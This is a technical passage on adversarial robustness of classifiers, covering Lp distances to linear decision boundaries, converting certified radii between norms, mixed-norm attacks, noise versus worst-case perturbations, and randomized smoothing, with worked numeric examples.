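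For L-infinity, each coordinate with a nonzero weight moves by a common step t, or by all the room it has if that is less. The distance is the value of t at which the score reaches zero. In the example, both coordinates have room for the unrestricted step of 10/7, so D∞ stays at 1.43.

For L2, coordinate i moves by λ|w_i|, or to its limit if that is closer, where λ is the value that brings the score to zero. The resulting perturbation is a multiple of w, clipped at the limits. Coordinates that are not at a limit must move in proportion to their weights, since otherwise moving one slightly more and another slightly less would give a shorter perturbation that still brings the score to zero. In the example, the unrestricted closest point (0.8, −0.6) lies within the limits, so D2 stays at 2.

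We can find t and λ without trial and error. As either one grows, the score falls at a constant rate until some coordinate reaches its limit, and then it falls more slowly. We can sort the values at which this happens, find the interval in which the score reaches zero, and solve one linear equation there. Hein and Andriushchenko show that each of the three procedures takes time of order d log d, most of it for sorting. The last line of the printed pseudocode for their L-infinity algorithm has the signs swapped, so implementations should follow the proof.

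The next table shows the effect of tightening the lower limit in the running example. The upper limit of 3 has no effect because both coordinates must decrease.

| Lower limit | D1 | D2 | D∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 2 | 1.43 |
| −1 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.43 |
| −0.5 | 2.83 | 2.01 | 1.43 |
| −0.25 | 2.92 | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| 1 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |

The L1 distance is the first to change because its attack moves one coordinate a long way. The order can be different when the coordinates have different limits. If only the first coordinate were fixed at 2, D1 would stay at 2.5, while D2 and D∞ would both rise to 2.5 because only the second coordinate could move. In the last row of the table, the lowest score within the limits is 7, at the point (1, 1), so every permitted input gets the same label and no attack can succeed.

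With two coordinates, the three attacks all end at the same point once the second coordinate reaches its limit, because the boundary then determines the first. They can still end at different points when there are three coordinates. Suppose three pixels have values between 0 and 1, with x = (0.3, 0.4, 0.9), and the classifier has w = (4, −2, 1) and b = 1.1. The score is 2.4. To lower the score, the first pixel can fall by at most 0.3, the second can rise by at most 0.6 and the third can fall by at most 0.9.

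| Norm | Distance without limits | Distance with limits | Closest point within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | (0, 1, 0.9) |
| L2 | 0.52 | 0.61 | (0, 0.88, 0.66) |
| L-infinity | 0.34 | 0.4 | (0, 0.8, 0.5) |

All three attacks turn the first pixel black. The L1 attack then turns the second pixel white and leaves the third unchanged. The L-infinity attack moves the second and third pixels by 0.4 each, and the L2 attack moves the second twice as far as the third because the second pixel's weight is twice as large.

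A common shortcut is to compute the attack without limits and then clip the result to the permitted range. Hein and Andriushchenko report that the main attack methods of the time did this. Clipping can make a successful attack fail. In the running example with limits [−1, 3], the unrestricted L1 attack leads to (2, −1.5), which is then clipped to (2, −1). The score there is 2, so the label doesn't change, although a perturbation of size 2.67 within the limits would have reached the boundary. Testing with clipped attacks can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is.

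On images, the L1 formula often corresponds to changing one pixel by more than its range allows. Suppose a classifier of 784-pixel images has weights that are all 0.1 or −0.1, and an image has a score of 5. Then D1 is 5/0.1 = 50, but a single pixel can change by at most 1, so the attacker has to change at least 50 pixels. Because the weights all have the same magnitude, spreading the change over many pixels leaves the distance at 50, as long as the pixels can change by that much in total in the directions that lower the score.

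### Where the formula comes from

Two publications from 1997 gave the formula for the distance from a point to a hyperplane. Melachrinoudis derived it for Lp norms in a paper on the smallest Lp norm of a hyperplane. Dbouk and Shanbhag credit this paper for both the distance and the closest point. Mangasarian's technical report *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997) gave a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm and applied it to classification. The journal version appeared in *Operations Research Letters* in 1999.

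Mangasarian looked for the plane with the smallest total distance to the points it misclassifies, given two sets that no plane separates perfectly. Earlier methods had minimised substitutes for these distances. If we scale w so that its dual norm is 1, the exact formula makes the absolute score equal to the distance, as dividing by ‖w‖₂ does for L2. For L1 distances, the largest absolute weight is then 1, so at least one of the d weights is 1 or −1. Fixing each weight in turn at 1 and then at −1 gives 2d linear programs, which standard software can solve. The solution with the smallest total distance is the optimal plane.

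Audet and colleagues write that others had derived the formula in different settings and that Mangasarian "appears to be the first" to use it explicitly for linear classification. The general result is probably older than either 1997 publication. Cobzaş, who works in approximation theory, calls it "a well-known formula".

Dbouk and Shanbhag later used the formula to attack systems that choose one of several classifiers at random for each input. A standard attack follows the average gradient of the classifiers' losses, and it can stall when their weights point in opposite directions. Suppose two equally likely classifiers have weights (3, 4) and (−3, −4), both with b = 10, and x is the origin. Both scores are 10 and the two gradients cancel, so an attack that starts at x never moves, although an L-infinity perturbation of size 10/7 is enough to reach either boundary. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack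 instead takes each classifier in turn and uses the smallest perturbation that reaches its boundary. They prove that, for two-class linear classifiers that all label the input correctly, this attack finds a perturbation within the budget that makes at least one classifier mislabel the input whenever such a perturbation exists.

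## Converting a robustness guarantee from one norm to another

A robustness guarantee is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size in a given norm changes an input's label. This size, called the certified radius, is a lower bound on the robustness margin. The proof often covers one norm while the expected attack is limited in another.

How tight a converted guarantee is depends on what we know about the classifier. If we know nothing about it, the radius may shrink by a factor of √d or even d. If it is linear and we know its weights, the conversion is exact. A useful intermediate case is a linear classifier whose L1 and L-infinity radii we know but whose weights we don't.

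### Inequalities between the norms

For every vector v with d entries,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁

The first inequality holds because the sum v₁² + … + v_d² includes the square of the largest entry in absolute value, and the other terms are nonnegative. For the second, squaring |v₁| + … + |v_d| gives the same sum of squares plus the products 2|v_i||v_j|, which are also nonnegative.

The reverse bounds depend on the number of entries:

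‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖∞, ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂, ‖v‖₁ ≤ d ‖v‖∞

‖v‖₂² is a sum of d squares, each at most ‖v‖∞², so ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖∞. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to (|v₁|, …, |v_d|) and (1, …, 1), which has length √d, gives ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂. Together, these two bounds give ‖v‖₁ ≤ d ‖v‖∞.

The perturbation (−2, −1) has size 2 in the L-infinity norm, 2.24 in the L2 norm and 3 in the L1 norm. The reverse bounds allow an L2 size of up to 2.83 and an L1 size of up to 3.16. All three norms are equal when a vector has a single nonzero entry, and the reverse bounds hold with equality when all its entries have the same magnitude, so no smaller factors would work for every vector.

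These inequalities are easy to reverse by mistake, and testing them on the vector (1, 1) is a quick check. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states that ‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖_p for p ≥ 2, but (1, 1) has L2 norm 1.41 and L-infinity norm 1. The paper's conclusion, that a budget in the Lp norm corresponds to an L2 budget larger by a factor of at most d^(1/2 − 1/p), is still right and follows from the correct inequality. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) states the chain of inequalities correctly but then reverses part of it in a parenthesis, which doesn't affect the result.

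### What a guarantee implies for any classifier

If one norm ball lies inside another, a guarantee for the larger ball covers the smaller one. The inequalities determine which balls fit inside which, and therefore the radius that carries over to each norm. The table applies to every classifier, linear or not.

| Known guarantee | Implied L1 radius | Implied L2 radius | Implied L-infinity radius |
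|---|---|---|---|
| L1 radius ε | ε | ε/√d | ε/d |
| L2 radius ε | ε | ε | ε/√d |
| L-infinity radius ε | ε | ε | ε |

For the robustness margins, the table gives D∞ ≤ D2 ≤ D1, with D2 ≤ √d D∞ and D1 ≤ √d D2. In the running example, D2 = 2 and d = 2, so D1 lies between 2 and 2.83, and D∞ lies between 1.41 and 2. Rotating the axes in the previous section produced these extremes.

In the table, an L-infinity guarantee keeps its full radius when converted to L2 or L1, and Göpfert and colleagues conclude that it is enough to show robustness in L-infinity. This is true at equal radii, but the L-infinity radii used in practice are small. For example, CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3072. Two common budgets for these images, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. A guarantee at the L-infinity budget implies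 an L2 radius of only 8/255, about 0.031, or roughly one sixteenth of the L2 budget.

Converting from L2 to L-infinity also gives too small a radius. An L2 guarantee of 0.5 implies an L-infinity radius of 0.5/√3072, about 0.009 or 2.3/255, which is less than 8/255. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 and the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 each contain points outside the other. The corners of the L-infinity ball are at an L2 distance of √3072 · 8/255, about 1.74, from the centre, so they lie outside the L2 ball. The L2 ball includes a change of 0.5 to a single colour value, which is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

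Neither the L2 ball nor the L-infinity ball contains the other when ε∞ < ε2 < √d ε∞. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) chose budgets so that no norm's ball contained another's, then checked whether successful attacks in one norm on ordinarily trained networks also stayed within the budgets for the others. No L1 attack stayed within the L-infinity budget, and no L-infinity attack stayed within the L1 budget. All the L2 attacks on MNIST digits stayed within the L-infinity budget, even though the L2 ball extends beyond the L-infinity ball.

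Despite that last result, their tests on MNIST show that an L-infinity guarantee is not good enough for L2 in practice. For one network trained for provable L-infinity robustness, they proved that L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1 could cause errors on at most 4.4 percent of the test images. For the same network, no images were certified at an L2 radius of 0.3. The inequalities give an L2 radius of only 0.1 for the images with the L-infinity guarantee. Attacks at an L2 radius of 0.3 caused errors on only 2.8 percent of the images, so the network may well be robust there, but this has not been proved.

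### Exact conversion for a linear classifier

When we know the weights, we don't need inequalities. All three distances have the same score in the numerator, so it cancels when we divide one by another:

D∞ = D2 · ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ and D1 = D2 · ‖w‖₂/‖w‖∞

In the running example, D∞ = 2 · 5/7 ≈ 1.43 and D1 = 2 · 5/4 = 2.5. In general, we multiply the old distance by its dual norm of the weight vector and divide by the dual norm for the new distance.

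The conversion factors depend on how evenly the weights are spread. The table shows four classifiers of 784-pixel images, each at an input with D2 = 1.

| Weights | D∞ | D2 | D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 784 equal | 1/28, about 0.036 | 1 | 28 |
| 100 equal, the rest zero | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| one nonzero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one of size 28, the other 783 of size 1 | 0.049 | 1 | 1.41 |

With equal weights, the L-infinity attacker benefits from changing every pixel, while the L1 attacker gains nothing from concentrating on one. With a single nonzero weight, only one pixel matters, and all three norms assign the same size to a change in one pixel. The classifier in the last row does badly in both L1 and L-infinity because the L1 attacker can concentrate on the pixel with the one large weight, and the many small weights add up for the L-infinity attacker. D2 alone would not distinguish this classifier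 from the others.

### Robustness curves

The conversion factors contain neither x nor b, so they are the same for every input. Göpfert and colleagues examine what this means for a whole data set using a robustness curve, which plots the error rate under attack against the budget ε. This error rate is one minus the remaining accuracy plotted earlier. They also define a margin curve, which counts any change of predicted label and therefore starts at zero.

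For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve horizontally. We can see this with the three inputs used earlier to illustrate signed distance, (2, 1), (1, −2) and the misclassified (−1, 2). The error rate is 1/3 without an attack. In L2 it rises to 2/3 at a budget of 1 and to 1 at a budget of 2. It reaches the same two rates at budgets of 1.25 and 2.5 in L1, and at 0.71 and 1.43 in L-infinity. Each L1 budget is 1.25 times the corresponding L2 budget.

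A linear classifier ranks its inputs from least to most robust in the same order in every norm. The ranking of different classifiers can change with the norm, because the factors that convert distances between norms depend on w. For example, a classifier with w = (5, 0) and b = 0 gives x = (2, 1) a score of 10 and a distance of 2 in all three norms. Compared with the running example, it is less robust in L1 (2 against 2.5), equally robust in L2 and more robust in L-infinity (2 against 1.43).

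The result also requires two classes and unrestricted inputs. In the three-class example from the previous section, the nearest class depends on the norm, and D1/D2 is 1.125 at (2, 1) but 1.16 at (2, 2). Limits on the inputs can also change the ratio, because they can increase the L1 distance without changing the L2 distance.

For a curved boundary, the shape of the curve itself can change. Göpfert and colleagues use a classifier whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁², and place inputs at an L2 distance of 1 from it. Two such inputs are enough to show the effect:

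| Input | Closest boundary point | D1 | D2 | D∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.21, −0.46) | (0.5, 0.25) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

Near the first input the parabola is level, and near the second it runs at 45 degrees, so it behaves locally like two linear classifiers with different weights. If the data consist of these two inputs in equal numbers, the L2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step. The L1 and L-infinity curves each rise in two steps, because the second input is more robust than the first in L1 but less robust in L-infinity. Göpfert and colleagues therefore warn against relying on linear classifiers to illustrate robustness in general, because they hide how much the choice of norm can matter.

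### Combining an L1 and an L-infinity guarantee

Now suppose that we know the L1 and L-infinity distances of a linear classifier but not its weights. A lower bound on D2 follows from

‖w‖₂² = |w₁||w₁| + … + |w_d||w_d| ≤ ‖w‖∞(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ‖w‖∞ ‖w‖₁

Dividing the squared score by both ends gives

D2² ≥ D1 · D∞

In the running example, the right side is 2.5 · 10/7, about 3.57, so D2 is at least 1.89. The two sides are equal when all the nonzero weights have the same magnitude, which is why the product of D1 and D∞ is 1 in the first three rows of the table of 784-pixel classifiers. In the last row, the product is only 0.07.

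If the classifier might not be linear, the same two guarantees are worth much less. All we know then is that the label stays the same in the union of an L1 ball of radius ε1 and an L-infinity ball of radius ε∞. Croce and Hein calculate the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside this union. They assume ε∞ < ε1 < d ε∞, since otherwise one of the two balls contains the other. The general inequalities give a radius of at least the larger of ε∞ and ε1/√d, but this uses only one guarantee at a time. The exact radius is

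√(ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)²/(d − 1))

A perturbation outside both balls has an entry larger than ε∞ in absolute value, and its absolute entries add up to more than ε1. The lower limit on its L2 norm comes from setting one entry to ε∞ and spreading the remaining ε1 − ε∞ evenly over the other d − 1 entries. Making the large entry any larger would increase the L2 norm even though the other entries could shrink, because ε∞ is already above the average entry, ε1/d.

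For a linear classifier, the guarantee extends from the union of the two balls to its convex hull, which consists of all line segments joining a point in one ball to a point in the other. If x + r and x + s both have positive scores, the score at any point on the segment between them is a weighted average of those two scores, so it is also positive. Croce and Hein express this in terms of half-spaces. A linear classifier assigns each label to one side of a hyperplane, and any half-space that contains both balls also contains their hull. A curved boundary can pass through the hull without entering either ball, so the guarantee may not extend to the hull for a nonlinear classifier.

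The radius of the largest L2 ball inside the hull is the smallest D2 that any linear classifier with these two guarantees can have. We can find it by looking for the worst weights. If the score is s, the L1 guarantee limits each absolute weight to s/ε1, and the L-infinity guarantee limits their sum to s/ε∞. To make ‖w‖₂ as large as possible, we set as many weights as we can to the individual limit and put whatever is left of the total on one more. The number of weights at the limit is k, the whole-number part of ε1/ε∞, and the last weight is a fraction α = ε1/ε∞ − k of the limit. This gives

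D2 ≥ ε1 / √(k + α²)

Croce and Hein prove the corresponding formula for every Lp norm with p between 1 and infinity. It has α^q in place of α² and a q-th root in place of the square root, and it does not contain the dimension d.

The next table compares the bounds for the running example and for an example with d = 784, ε∞ = 1 and ε1 = 25.

| L2 radius from | Running example | d = 784, ε∞ = 1, ε1 = 25 |
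|---|---|---|
| the better single guarantee, any classifier | 1.77 | 1 |
| the union, any classifier | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| √(ε1 · ε∞), linear classifier | 1.89 | 5 |
| the convex hull, linear classifier | 2 | 5 |

In the running example, ε1/ε∞ is 1.75, so k = 1 and α = 0.75. The hull formula gives 2.5/√1.5625 = 2, which is the true value of D2. The hull of the square and the diamond is an octagon with one side along the decision boundary, between the diamond's bottom corner and the square's lower left corner. The disc of radius 2 touches that side. The union has a notch between the same two corners, and the bottom of the notch is only 1.79 from x.

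The hull formula always gives the exact D2 when there are two coordinates, because one weight is always at the limit and the other is the remainder. With more coordinates, it can give a value below D2. For the three-pixel classifier with w = (4, −2, 1) and score 2.4, it gives 0.48, while the true distance is 0.52 if pixel values are unrestricted.

The advantage of the hull over the union grows with dimension. Croce and Hein show that it is greatest when ε1/ε∞ is near √d, where the ratio of the two radii is roughly d^(1/4)/√2, or about 3.8 for 784 inputs and 5.3 for 3072. In their experiments, they kept the L2 and L-infinity budgets in line with earlier work and used the hull formula, approximately √(ε1 · ε∞), to choose an L1 budget that gives slightly more than the desired L2 radius. For MNIST, with ε∞ = 0.1 and an L2 budget of 0.3, they set ε1 to 1, which gives a radius of 0.316. The union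 formula gives only 0.105. The hull result applies to certain neural networks because they are linear within regions around each input.

### Attacks that mix two norms

An adversary might also combine perturbations in two norms. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, study an adversary who uses a fraction β of the allowed perturbation size in one norm and 1 − β of the allowed size in the other. They prove that against a linear classifier this adversary does no better than one who picks the more damaging norm for each input.

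A mixed perturbation βr + (1 − β)s changes the score by β(w·r) + (1 − β)(w·s). This is a weighted average of the changes from r and s, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. In the running example, a perturbation within an L1 budget of 2 lowers the score by at most 8, one within an L-infinity budget of 1 by at most 7, and an even mixture of the two by at most 7.5. The mixed perturbations make up the convex hull of the two balls, so the same bound gives a linear classifier its larger L2 radius.

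The result depends on the two perturbations sharing one budget. An adversary who could apply both at full size would lower the score by 15, more than enough to change the label, although neither perturbation changes it alone.

Combining L1 and L-infinity perturbations can strengthen an attack on a nonlinear classifier. Tramèr and Boneh construct a task with one strong feature, which agrees with the label about 98 percent of the time, and at least 200 weak features that each carry a little information about it. An L-infinity attack can overwhelm the weak features but barely change the strong one, while an L1 attack can reverse the strong feature but has too little budget left to cancel the weak ones. A suitable nonlinear classifier has an error rate of at most 35 percent against an adversary who must choose between these attacks. A mixed attack can erase the strong feature with a third of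 the L1 budget and cancel the weak ones with two thirds of the L-infinity budget. The input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time.

Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on CIFAR-10 against both L1 and L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy was 61.1 percent when the adversary chose one norm per image and 58.0 percent when the adversary could mix the two. They take the results as consistent with a network that is nearly linear around each image, although mixing did lower accuracy by about three points. Combining L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts was more effective, lowering accuracy from 65.7 to 56.0 percent for a network trained against those two attacks. Rotations and shifts rearrange the pixels instead of adding a vector from a fixed ball, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that combining them with L-infinity noise can be stronger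 than choosing one attack per image, even against a linear classifier.

The averaging argument also covers attacks that may change only a few coordinates, but by any permitted amount. The set of inputs that such an attack can reach, often called an L0 ball, is not convex. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ_0 Attacks*, describe its convex hull when each coordinate has a lower and an upper limit. They measure each change as a fraction of the distance from the original value to the limit in that direction. If the attacker may change t coordinates, the hull consists of all inputs within the limits whose fractions add up to at most t. For an input at the centre of a cube from −1 to 1, this is the part of the L1 ball of radius t that lies inside the cube.

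A linear score has the same minimum over the hull as over the original set, so we can find it by adding the t largest reductions that single coordinates can achieve. With limits of −1 and 3 in the running example, the first coordinate can lower the score by 9 and the second by 8. Changing one coordinate therefore can't flip the label, but changing both can lower the score by 17. If we kept the condition on the fractions but dropped the limits, we would get a looser bound of 2 · 9 = 18. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used the exact calculation in a neural network verifier, making it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

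### Scaling budgets with the dimension

To compare attacks in different norms, researchers need budgets that are comparable in some sense. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, propose

ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p)

A perturbation that changes each of the d coordinates by ε∞ has Lp size ε∞·d^(1/p). For d = 3072 and ε∞ = 8/255, this gives an L2 budget of 1.74 and an L1 budget of 96.4. The common L2 budget of 0.5 is much smaller, so it does not follow this rule.

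The scaling assumes that the perturbation is spread evenly over the coordinates, and that a given change per pixel is equally noticeable at any image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also justify it as a way to keep the ratio of the image's L2 length to the perturbation's steady across norms and dimensions. For p of at least 2, the scaling caps the perturbation's L2 length at the same value in every norm, but under L1 an attacker can exceed that value by concentrating the changes on fewer coordinates. An L1 budget of 96.4 allows 96 colour values to change from 0 to 1, which gives an L2 length of about 9.8 instead of the intended 1.74.

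Scaled budgets also make some attackers stronger than others. The scaled L-infinity ball lies inside the scaled L2 ball, which lies inside the scaled L1 ball, so the L1 attacker is always at least as strong as the other two. In the running example with ε∞ = 1, the L-infinity attack lowers the score by 7, the L2 attack by √2 · 5 ≈ 7.07, and the L1 attack by 2 · 4 = 8. The three are equally strong only when all the weights have the same magnitude. If only one weight is nonzero, the L2 attack is √d times as strong as the L-infinity attack.

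*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* sets the L2 budget to √d times the L-infinity budget for what it calls a fair comparison on linear classifiers. If no weight is zero, the two perturbations then have the same Euclidean length, but the L2 perturbation points in the most damaging direction for that length.

When the weights have similar magnitudes, the rule makes the choice of norm nearly irrelevant, which is why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it. If a typical weight has size a, each attack changes the score by about d · a · ε∞. Standard neural network initialisation gives each weight a typical size of 1/√d, so the score of a single linear unit changes by about √d · ε∞. The same change per pixel therefore moves the score about twice as far with 3072 inputs as with 784.

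## Relating the distance to random noise

The probability that random noise flips a linear classifier's label depends on the classifier only through D2. Suppose we add independent noise to each coordinate, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The label then flips with probability

Φ(−D2/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. In the running example D2 is 2, so noise with σ = 1 flips the label with probability Φ(−2), about 2.3 percent.

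### Only the component along w matters

Noise n changes the score by w·n. This change is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with variance σ²w₁² + … + σ²w_d² = σ²‖w‖₂². Its standard deviation is σ‖w‖₂, which is 5 in the example when σ = 1. The label flips if the score falls by more than 10, which is two standard deviations. For any linear classifier, the required change is |w·x + b|/(σ‖w‖₂) = D2/σ standard deviations.

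We can also see this by rotating the axes so that the first lies along w. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every coordinate has the same distribution in every direction, so its first coordinate has standard deviation σ after the rotation. The other coordinates only move x parallel to the boundary, so the number of dimensions doesn't affect how often the noise flips the label. For a 784-pixel image with D2 = 2, noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 28, fourteen times the distance to the boundary, but flips the label only 2.3 percent of the time.

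Doubling σ to 2 raises the probability in the example to 16 percent, and σ = 4 raises it to 31 percent. The probability never reaches 50 percent, because half of all noise vectors move x away from the boundary.

If some coordinates are noisier than others, the direction of w matters as well. Suppose the noise in the running example has standard deviation 2 in one coordinate and 0.5 in the other. The label flips 5.7 percent of the time if the first coordinate is the noisier one and 11 percent if the second is, because the second has the larger weight.

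### The gap between random and worst-case perturbations

A random perturbation of length L typically has a component of about L/√d along w, because its squared length is spread equally, on average, over d perpendicular directions. To reach the boundary, this component must be about D2, so L must be about √d · D2. For d = 784, a random perturbation must be about 28 times as long as the worst-case one.

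At that length, roughly 16 percent of random perturbations cross the boundary. For only 1 percent to cross, the normal approximation gives a length of about 12 times D2 (28/2.33). Fawzi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the ratio of this length to D2 for crossing probabilities below 1/12. For 1 percent and d = 784, their bounds are about 8.6 and 19.2.

They also measured the gap on MNIST, using a linear support vector machine that distinguishes 4s from 5s on images scaled to length 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, and random perturbations needed an average length of 0.97 to flip 1 percent of labels. The ratio is about 12, as the normal approximation predicts. The random perturbations were also longer than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit, which was 0.72.

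### Noise drawn from L1 and L-infinity balls

Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to noise drawn uniformly from an Lp ball. They look for the smallest ball radius at which the noise flips the label with probability at least ε, and compare it with the Lp distance to the boundary. For small ε, the ratio of the two equals

d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

up to constants that depend only on ε. For p = 2 the factor is √d. For L-infinity it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, and for L1 it is d‖w‖∞/‖w‖₂. The table gives the factor for three classifiers of 784-pixel images.

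| Weights | L1 noise | L2 noise | L-infinity noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| one of size 28, the other 783 of size 1 | 555 | 28 | 20.5 |
| one nonzero | 784 | 28 | 1 |

When the weights are spread evenly, random noise is weaker than the worst case by a factor of √d in all three norms. When a single pixel has all the weight, the L-infinity gap disappears, and uniform noise with a range 2 percent larger than D∞ flips the label 1 percent of the time. The L1 gap grows to d, because an attacker can put the entire perturbation on that pixel, while random L1 noise spreads it over all 784.

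The factor varies this much because the worst-case distance varies. When we multiply the factor by the Lp distance, the dual norm cancels and leaves d^(1/p) · D2. The amount of random noise that a linear classifier tolerates therefore depends on D2, whichever of these balls the noise comes from.

For weights that point in a random direction, Franceschi and colleagues show that the L-infinity factor approaches 0.8√d, or about 22 for 784 pixels. The L1 factor grows like √(2d ln d), which is about 100. They tested an estimate based on these limits on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. With one fitted constant, the estimate closely matched the measured tolerance to noise for every p they tried, and the same constant worked for the VGG-19 network. Rounding errors resemble uniform L-infinity noise, so the theory also predicts how coarsely one can round pixel values.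 VGG-19 gave most photographs the same label after their pixel values were rounded to 3 bits.

### Randomized smoothing

We can also compute the distance from how often noise flips the label. If a share p_A of noisy copies keeps the label, then p_A = Φ(D2/σ), and solving for the distance gives D2 = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

Randomized smoothing applies this formula to classifiers of any kind. It starts from a base classifier, usually a neural network, and builds a smoothed classifier that returns whichever class the base classifier most often assigns to noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no L2 perturbation smaller than

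R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Here p_A is the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. With two classes p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Others had proved smaller radii earlier, using methods from differential privacy and information theory. *Position*, a 2025 paper on the limits of certification, rates the worst-case approach behind this formula as the best-performing of the three.

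The proof works by finding the base classifier whose probability of returning label A would fall most if an adversary moved the input by δ. We know only that the base classifier gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies. Moving the input moves the centre of the noise, which makes some points more likely and others less. The ratio of the new probability density to the old one at a point z depends only on δ·z. The worst classifier assigns label A to the points where this ratio is smallest, which form a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ, so it is a linear classifier. Its boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input, so the adversary needs a perturbation of at least that length to overturn the vote.

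If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its labels, because more than half of the noisy copies always fall on the same side of the boundary as the input, and R is exactly D2. In the running example with σ = 1, the share of noisy copies that get the same label as the input is Φ(2), or about 97.7 percent, so R = Φ⁻¹(Φ(2)) = 2.

For a neural network we can't compute p_A exactly, so we estimate it by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. If the bound is not above one half, their procedure abstains. The table applies the same confidence level to the running example, assuming the votes split in the expected proportions.

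| σ | Share of agreeing votes | R from the exact share | R from 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 2 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 97.7% | 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 69.1% | 2 | 1.95 |

Small values of σ do worst because the formula then depends on very rare events. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ.

σ also affects a neural network's accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier correctly classified 67 percent of unperturbed images with σ = 0.25 and 44 percent with σ = 1. The larger σ allowed them to certify larger radii, including a radius of 3 for 12 percent of the images.

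The certified radius can also be far smaller than the true robust radius when the base classifier isn't linear. In a one-dimensional example from Cohen and colleagues, the base classifier gives one label within 0.61 of the origin and another label everywhere else. With σ = 1, the second label wins the vote at every point, so no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. But the vote at the origin is only 54% to 46%, which gives a certified radius of 0.1 there.

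### Matching the noise to the norm

Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm because its density is constant on spheres around the mean, so the effect of a shift depends only on the shift's Euclidean length. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if we know only the vote shares, the perturbations we can guarantee won't change the prediction form exactly an L2 ball.

For L1, researchers first used Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) found that uniform noise works better. For all three distributions, if the noise coordinates are independent, the paper gives the certified L1 radius as the inverse distribution function of the noise in a single coordinate, evaluated at p_A. The next table applies this formula to noise with standard deviation 1.

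| Share of agreeing votes | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.70 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close, and Laplace noise when it is nearly unanimous. This fits a theorem by Yang and colleagues that, when the correct class barely wins, the best noise has a density that is constant on cubes for L1 and on spheres for L2. In tests on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 1, they certified correct labels for 59 percent of images with uniform noise and 39 percent with Laplace noise.

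Those networks were trained on noisy images, which is essential. With such training, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists a certified accuracy of 69.8 percent for uniform noise at an L1 radius of 0.5. Without it, the figure is 10.2 percent, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

In the running example, D1 is 2.5, but Gaussian smoothing certifies an L1 radius of only 2. Uniform noise between −10 and 10 in each coordinate leaves the label unchanged 62.5 percent of the time, so the formula gives a certified radius of 20 · (0.625 − 0.5) = 2.5. This radius equals D1 because one weight is larger than all the others combined. With many weights of similar size, the certified radius is well below D1.

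### The limit for L-infinity

The usual way to certify an L-infinity radius is to certify an L2 radius by Gaussian smoothing and divide it by √d. Certifying the common L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore requires the L2 radius of 1.74 calculated earlier. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for at most 14 percent of CIFAR-10 images at the smaller L2 radius of 1.5. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the same L-infinity radius requires an L2 radius of about 12.

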